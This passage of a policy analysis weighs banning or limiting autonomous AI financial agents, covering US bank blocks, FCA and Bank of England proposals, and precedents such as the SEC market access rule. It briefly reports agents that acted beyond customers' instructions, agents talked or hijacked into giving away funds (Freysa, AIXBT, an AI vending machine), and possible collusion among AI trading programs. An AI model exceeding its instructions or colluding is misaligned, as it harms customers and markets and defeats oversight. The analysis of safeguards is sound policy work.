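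The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't give the number of agents, the actions they tried or any amount of money lost. Reuters had not independently confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). A spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named, told Axios it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, receives a daily count of blocked agents and called it "not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). He thought few people were using agents this way, but his count would not include agents that imitate a person well.

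The claim that agents exceeded their instructions is the hardest part to check, because the banks don't know what the instructions were. If a customer told an agent to move savings to whichever account pays the most interest, the bank would see only an unexpected transfer. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that had gone rogue. The report is therefore weak evidence about how often agents misbehave, but better evidence that banks lack a reliable way to identify agents, a safeguard that somebody could build.

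A person in the industry told Dunya News that if a customer has shared a password, the bank can't treat the agent's transactions as unauthorised. Customers who don't know this may expect a refund, as after a card theft, and not get one.

### Documented losses

The losses with published amounts come mostly from cryptocurrency and from experiments.

| Date | What happened | Loss in dollars | Limit that would have reduced it |
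|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | Faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes | More than 460 million | Order cap, faster kill switch |
| Early 2024 | Faked video call at Arup | About 25 million | Approved payees, delay |
| November 2024 | A player talked Freysa out of its fund | About 47,000 | Cap on each transfer |
| February 2025 | Operator bought eggs without asking | 31 | Confirmation by the card company |
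| March 2025 | An intruder used the control panel of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent, to make it send funds | About 106,000 | Cap, approved payees |
| December 2025 | *Wall Street Journal* staff talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its stock | More than 1,000 | Minimum prices, spending cap |
| February 2026 | An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to send a stranger a small gift of tokens and sent its whole holding | About 250,000 on paper | Cap on each transfer |

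Neither of the two largest losses involved an autonomous AI agent. Knight's software followed fixed rules, and the Arup employee made the transfers personally. The largest loss caused by an agent, that of the Lobstar Wilde tokens, was partly notional because the recipient could sell them for only a fraction of their listed value.

The table probably understates losses at banks, because anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain, while a bank has little reason to publish its customers' mistakes. Cryptocurrency agents also usually run without the checks that banks apply, so their losses are weak evidence of how an agent would perform with a cap and a list of approved payees. Still, a simple external limit would have reduced every loss in the table, and most of these limits are decades old. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight 12 million dollars for lacking order checks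 that a rule already required.

### Market-wide effects

A cap protects each customer separately, so it does little against a problem that spreads across many accounts. Suppose a million people use agents built on the same model, each with a cap of 500 dollars a day. If a false rumour led the agents to treat a bank as failing, they could withdraw 500 million dollars from it in a day without any of them exceeding its cap. The same could happen if another bank offered a better interest rate. Each withdrawal would be legal and might even be sensible for that customer.

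Nobody has recorded an event like this, and there is no good estimate of how likely it is. The Financial Stability Board treats it as a general risk of relying on common models and data, which can lead firms to sell or withdraw at the same time and worsen a crisis. Customers can already do this with their phones, but agents would do it faster and at any hour.

External limits can still help here if they apply to the whole market. US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent in a day, and close until the next day if it falls by 20 percent. A central bank or payment system could in principle slow agents' withdrawals in the same way, but only if it could tell which withdrawals came from agents. Such a pause gives people time to check whether a rumour is true, but it doesn't prevent collusion, which causes no sudden movement to trigger it.

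## The case for and against banning autonomous financial agents

In October 2026, several large US banks began blocking agents supplied by other companies from acting in customers' accounts, without waiting for a reliable way to identify agents.

### What the banks block

JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon announced his bank's block on outside agents on a call with investors. He said that letting any in was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) gives the terms at three banks, and Axios reporter Mills described a fourth block, at Morgan Stanley.

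| Bank | What outside agents can't do | What customers can still do | What would end the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Log in or act in accounts | Share data through open banking providers | The bank finishes its own protective tools |
| Bank of America | Use deposits freely | Approve payments themselves | Protocols that settle who is liable |
| Citigroup | Log in or make transactions | Give certain providers read-only access | None reported |
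| Morgan Stanley | Use the bank's platforms | Not reported | None reported |

The blocks at JPMorgan and Bank of America are suspensions because each bank named a condition for lifting its block, but each bank alone decides when that condition is met. MiFIR requires ESMA to review its product bans at least every six months, while nobody outside JPMorgan has to check whether its tools are ready. A customer who disagrees can change banks or give an agent their password without telling the bank.

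Scalable Capital, a German bank, chose a milder restriction than a ban in August 2026. It let customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which could analyse a portfolio and place trades that the customer approved. The assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

### Safety and deposits

The banks' main safety reasons for restricting agents are that they can't tell whether a customer asked for what an agent is doing, and that nobody has settled who pays when an agent gets a payment wrong. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the secure-login standards group FIDO Alliance, says that limiting or blocking agents is right while they lack verifiable credentials. The banks' reasons support a suspension better than a permanent ban, since a credentials standard and a liability rule would remove them.

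Banks also have a commercial reason to oppose these agents. The average US checking account pays 0.1 percent interest, and an agent could move idle cash to an account paying 3.3 to 5 percent. A customer with 10,000 dollars would then earn at least 330 dollars a year instead of 10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that earn no interest. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo calculated that paying 3 percent on all of it would cost the three banks 47 billion dollars a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

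That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because an agent would not move the money customers need for bills. If the banks had to pay 3 percent on only a quarter of these deposits, the cost would be about 12 billion dollars. Most of the banks' loss would be their customers' gain, so a regulator weighing a ban should not count that part as harm. The economist's other argument deserves more weight, because banks use low-interest deposits to fund lending, and faster withdrawals can make a bank run worse.

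Blocking outside agents guards against both fraud and the loss of deposits, so the banks' statements can't show which reason matters more, but their later behaviour could. A bank that mainly fears fraud should accept outside agents once they can prove who they are, and should hold its own agents to the same limits. A bank that mainly fears losing deposits would let agents pay electricity bills but keep blocking transfers to savings accounts at other banks.

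So far the signs are mixed. JPMorgan is building its own tools, but Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, writes that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to gain access. Meta, which launched its Muse assistant in September, is developing a protocol with the software company Sierra that would let an agent identify itself. According to Albu, US regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions.

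### What regulators and legislators propose

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, asked a departing official, Sheldon Mills, to study the effects of AI on retail finance. *The Mills Review* (2026) sorts AI tools by the customer's role. An "approver" signs off each transfer the AI prepares. An "observer" sets limits in advance and checks afterwards what the AI has done, so only an observer has an autonomous financial agent.

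He did not recommend a ban. He expects firms to automate routine, easily reversed tasks and to keep stronger controls on large sums. He also doubts that full autonomy would suit current rules or the British public. In a survey of 5,026 adults for the review, 36 percent said they would use AI that only made recommendations, 30 percent AI that asked permission each time, and 20 percent AI that acted alone towards preset goals.

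One of the review's seven recommendations is to build the foundations for finance run by agents, including a verifiable identity for each agent so that a firm can tell who is acting, for whom and with what authority. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the UK does not yet define agent identity.

The FCA's approach is closer to licensing than to a ban. Under *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), published on 24 November, a company may need authorisation once its agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). The FCA can act against companies that operate without permission. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator also wants clear limits on what agents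 do.

Banks have to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, adds that the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all. One British bank could therefore refuse such payments while another accepted them. That would at least let researchers compare the two banks' customers, as they compared Finnish gamblers who lost their usual machines with those who kept them. A common framework may follow, since the FCA plans one covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

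In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across whole markets if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank has not decided to build one. It is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents lead to herding, where many traders do the same thing at once.

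*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff, suggests a different kind of kill switch. Authorities could cut agents off from card networks and payment systems, since an agent without them can't do much at scale. Agents would use a ring-fenced part of the financial system, and people would keep their freedom over their own money. The cutoff would not stop an agent that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, at least until it tried to exchange the coins for ordinary money.

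In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), released in June, would protect agents' access by giving users of large online platforms a right to appoint an agent that acts "on the same terms as a user". It would apply to services with more than 50 million US customers, and its definitions include personal finance, so it may cover the largest banks.

A platform could turn away an agent whose provider had not registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or one that the customer had dismissed. It could also set reasonable security standards. But if it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to report the refusal to the FTC, explain it to the provider and allow time for a repair, provisionally 14 days. The October blocks would be hard to defend under these terms, because they shut out agents without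 examining any of them.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it is now before a Senate committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not establish who bears the loss when an agent does something the customer never authorised. Bank of America intends to keep its block until that question is answered, so the bill could reopen accounts to agents while the question is still open. The draft does require the FTC to write detailed rules with three financial regulators within a year, and those rules might fill the gap.

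### Reasons to ban agents, and replies

In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face published a paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. They ranked systems by how much control people hand over, from a program that only processes text to one that writes and runs new code without fixed constraints. They argued mainly that risk rises with each step, because a system with more control can do more damage when it is wrong. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than two thousand incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

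Mitchell and her colleagues favour systems that leave people some control. An agent that pays bills under a spending cap isn't fully autonomous in their sense, because the bank enforces the cap and the agent can't rewrite it. Their argument applies much better to an agent that holds a wallet key or trades with nobody watching.

Another argument for a ban is that agents can quickly make payments that can't be reversed. A bank can often reverse a card payment weeks later, but an instant transfer is usually final within seconds, and nobody can recall a cryptocurrency transfer. An agent can also repeat a mistake many times before its owner notices. This is a good reason to keep agents off irreversible payment systems or to delay their first payment to a new recipient, but a weaker reason to stop them from paying by card.

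Banks' most direct objection is that liability is unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than they had in mind, though the agent arguably followed the instruction. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, a bank must refund most unauthorised transfers. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access and hadn't yet told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. Beliūnas argues that sharing a password with an agent may therefore move the loss from the bank to the customer. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person here.

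Legislators could settle this question with a few paragraphs of law, so it supports a suspension at most. But a suspension can remove the pressure to settle it, because banks bear none of the losses while agents are blocked and so have little reason to hurry.

### Reasons to repair agents, and replies

External limits would have reduced every loss listed in the previous section. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association of auditors and security specialists, told Daly that companies should reassess their controls whenever they update a model, connect a new tool or widen an agent's mandate. Any of those changes might cause a model-level safeguard to fail, but a cap of 200 dollars a day would still stop payments at that amount.

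Supporters of a ban reply that caps do little to stop a million agents from withdrawing money on the same day, or a seller from tricking an agent into choosing the worse of two products.

Asking the customer to confirm each payment would catch some bad purchases. But Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to be involved in every action an agent takes, so banks would probably have to ask only about new payees and large sums, and accept some small mistakes.

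Refunds deal with the mistakes that remain. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, usually up to 85,000 pounds, with the sending and receiving companies sharing the cost. A similar rule for agents would give banks a reason to build good limits. It would also give customers less reason to choose a careful agent, and it would be hard to apply to the New York hotel, where nobody committed fraud.

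The main benefit of autonomous financial agents is to savers. British customers keep about 300 billion pounds in low-interest accounts, according to the Mills Review. If agents moved half of that money to accounts paying two percentage points more, customers would gain about 3 billion pounds a year. People who are busy or find finance confusing might gain most, because they are the least likely to switch accounts themselves.

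That estimate should be lowered for several reasons. Banks might respond by charging fees for accounts that are now free. The company behind an agent could steer customers towards products that pay it a commission. In the Mills survey, the 24 percent who said they could not be persuaded to use AI for their finances tended to be older and poorer, so some of the people who could gain most would not use an agent.

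A ban on payments also preserves part of the benefit of financial agents. A read-only agent can still tell a customer that another account pays more, and the customer can move the money. An agent that acts alone adds something only for people who would ignore that message. That group may be large, since few people switch accounts, but its size should be measured. A bank could send the advice to one group of customers, offer automatic transfers to another, and compare how much money moved in each group.

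### Banning one configuration: the market access rule

US securities regulators faced a similar choice over automated trading. In the late 2000s, some brokers let customers' computers send orders directly to stock exchanges under the broker's name, without checking the orders first. One research firm estimated that this "naked" access accounted for 38 percent of US share trading.

The danger was how quickly a faulty program could place orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered one that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If someone took two minutes to notice, the program would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

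In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule. It requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange, block those that exceed the customer's credit limit or look like mistakes, and keep direct and exclusive control of the checks. The rule in effect banned unfiltered access but left automated trading legal, so a trading firm could keep the same program as long as its orders passed through the broker's checks.

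The SEC put the limit at a point every order had to pass, so it did not need to judge whether the programs were good, which would have been nearly impossible. A payment agent's orders pass through a bank in the same way.

Knight Capital's faulty orders came a year after brokers had to comply with the rule, but Knight lacked the required checks, so its loss is better evidence about enforcement than about the filter. The comparison with banks is also imperfect because brokers knew which customers had direct access. A similar rule for banks would first require a way to identify agents.

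### Banning a whole activity: short selling in 2008

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. In September 2008, as banks were failing, the United States, Britain and many other countries banned short selling of financial shares, and some banned it for all shares. Regulators feared that short sellers were driving prices down. The American ban initially covered 799 companies and lasted less than three weeks.

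In a 2013 study of 30 countries, the economists Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano compared shares under short-selling bans with other shares. They could do this because countries started and ended their bans on different dates and covered different shares. Banned shares became harder to trade because the gap between buying and selling prices widened, especially for small companies. Their prices also took longer to reflect news, above all bad news.

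The bans generally did not support prices either. American financial shares may be an exception, but they rose as the government announced its plan to rescue the banks, so the ban may not have contributed to the rise. A few months later, Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, said he thought the ban's costs had outweighed its benefits.

Banning AI agents from trading could do damage similar to that of the 2008 short-selling bans if the agents come to supply much of the buying and selling in a market. The comparison is weaker for agents that pay bills, since nobody relies on those to set prices. It also has limits for trading, because economists had studied short selling for decades before 2008 and have little experience of markets full of AI agents. The 2008 bans may be most useful as a guide to designing a suspension. Beber and Pagano could measure the harm only because the bans differed.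 A regulator that suspended AI trading in some shares but not in similar ones could compare the two groups to see whether the suspension was helping.

### Four versions of a financial agent

The Mills Review and the market access rule both distinguish what an agent may do from whether it may exist. The table makes the same distinction for four versions and applies the four senses of "unrepairable" to each.

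| Version | Does no fix exist? | Do fixes come too late? | Does repair cost more than the agent is worth? | Is nobody able to make people apply the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | No | Only for data already leaked | No | Only while customers share passwords |
| Capped payments | No | No, if the bank enforces the cap | Probably not | Only for private wallets |
| Uncapped transfers | No, because a cap is a fix | Yes, once the money has settled | Not for most customers | Only for private wallets |
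| Unsupervised trading | Unknown for collusion | Possibly, in a fast crash | Unknown | Not at licensed brokers, but possibly abroad |

The worst outcome of giving an agent read-only access is that someone deceives it into passing on private information, which nobody can take back. But the bank can limit what the agent sees, for example by hiding full account numbers, and can cancel its key. Banks that block agents from logging in with customers' passwords have mostly kept read-only access, so the people who know the risks best treat its safeguards as repairable. Evidence that criminals regularly used data from these agents to choose and deceive victims would weaken that judgement, particularly if hiding the most sensitive details did not help.

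Whether to ban agents that make capped payments depends mostly on how often customers lose money, and nobody has published that figure. With a cap of 200 dollars a day, a thief can take 2,000 dollars from a customer who checks the account every ten days. If the agent saves that customer 50 dollars' worth of time a year, it is worth having as long as fewer than one customer in 40 suffers such a loss each year. If the bank sends an alert for each payment and the customer notices within a day, the loss falls to 200 dollars and the threshold rises to one in four.

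A bank could measure the real rate in a trial of a few thousand customers. If the rate stayed well above one in 40 after the bank added alerts, a ban would be justified. A suspension like JPMorgan's is defensible until banks can recognise an agent and apply a separate cap to it, but when it ends should depend on whether banks can identify agents, not on one bank's opinion of its own tools.

If transfers are uncapped, a customer with 30,000 dollars in the account can lose all of it. The agent's benefit is still 50 dollars a year, so it is worth having only if fewer than one customer in 600 loses everything each year. It would have to be 15 times as safe as the capped version at its ten-day setting. No test of AI agents comes close to showing that level of safety, and even the agents that look safest can fail, as Freysa did after refusing 481 times.

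The strongest case is for banning agents that can move money without a limit, which resembles the ban on unfiltered access because both forbid a missing safeguard. Most customers would lose little, since an agent managing their savings could still move any amount between accounts in their own name, which keeps the money out of a thief's reach. This exception would not slow a bank run, so a regulator might also limit how much agents can transfer out of any one bank each day.

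The case for banning uncapped transfers would be weaker if transfers could be reliably recalled or if a solvent party guaranteed refunds. Private cryptocurrency wallets are a separate problem because no bank stands between the agent and the money. A ban there would be as hard to enforce as a cap, so the realistic options are to regulate the exchanges where people convert coins into ordinary money and the companies that sell wallets.

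A broker can limit losses and cap leverage, as ESMA required for contracts for difference, to stop an unsupervised trading agent from ruining the customer who uses it. The market access rule already covers runaway orders in the United States, and exchanges can halt trading in a crash.

Collusion may be the one harm that repaired safeguards can't prevent, because account limits don't catch it and it isn't known whether supervisors could reliably identify the programs involved. Researchers could test this by putting programs known to collude into a simulated market alongside ordinary ones and asking supervisors to identify them. If supervisors repeatedly failed and real prices showed signs of the same pattern, that would support suspending learning programs in the affected markets. If supervisors succeeded, they could require firms to retrain the programs they caught, and the case for a general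 ban would be much weaker.
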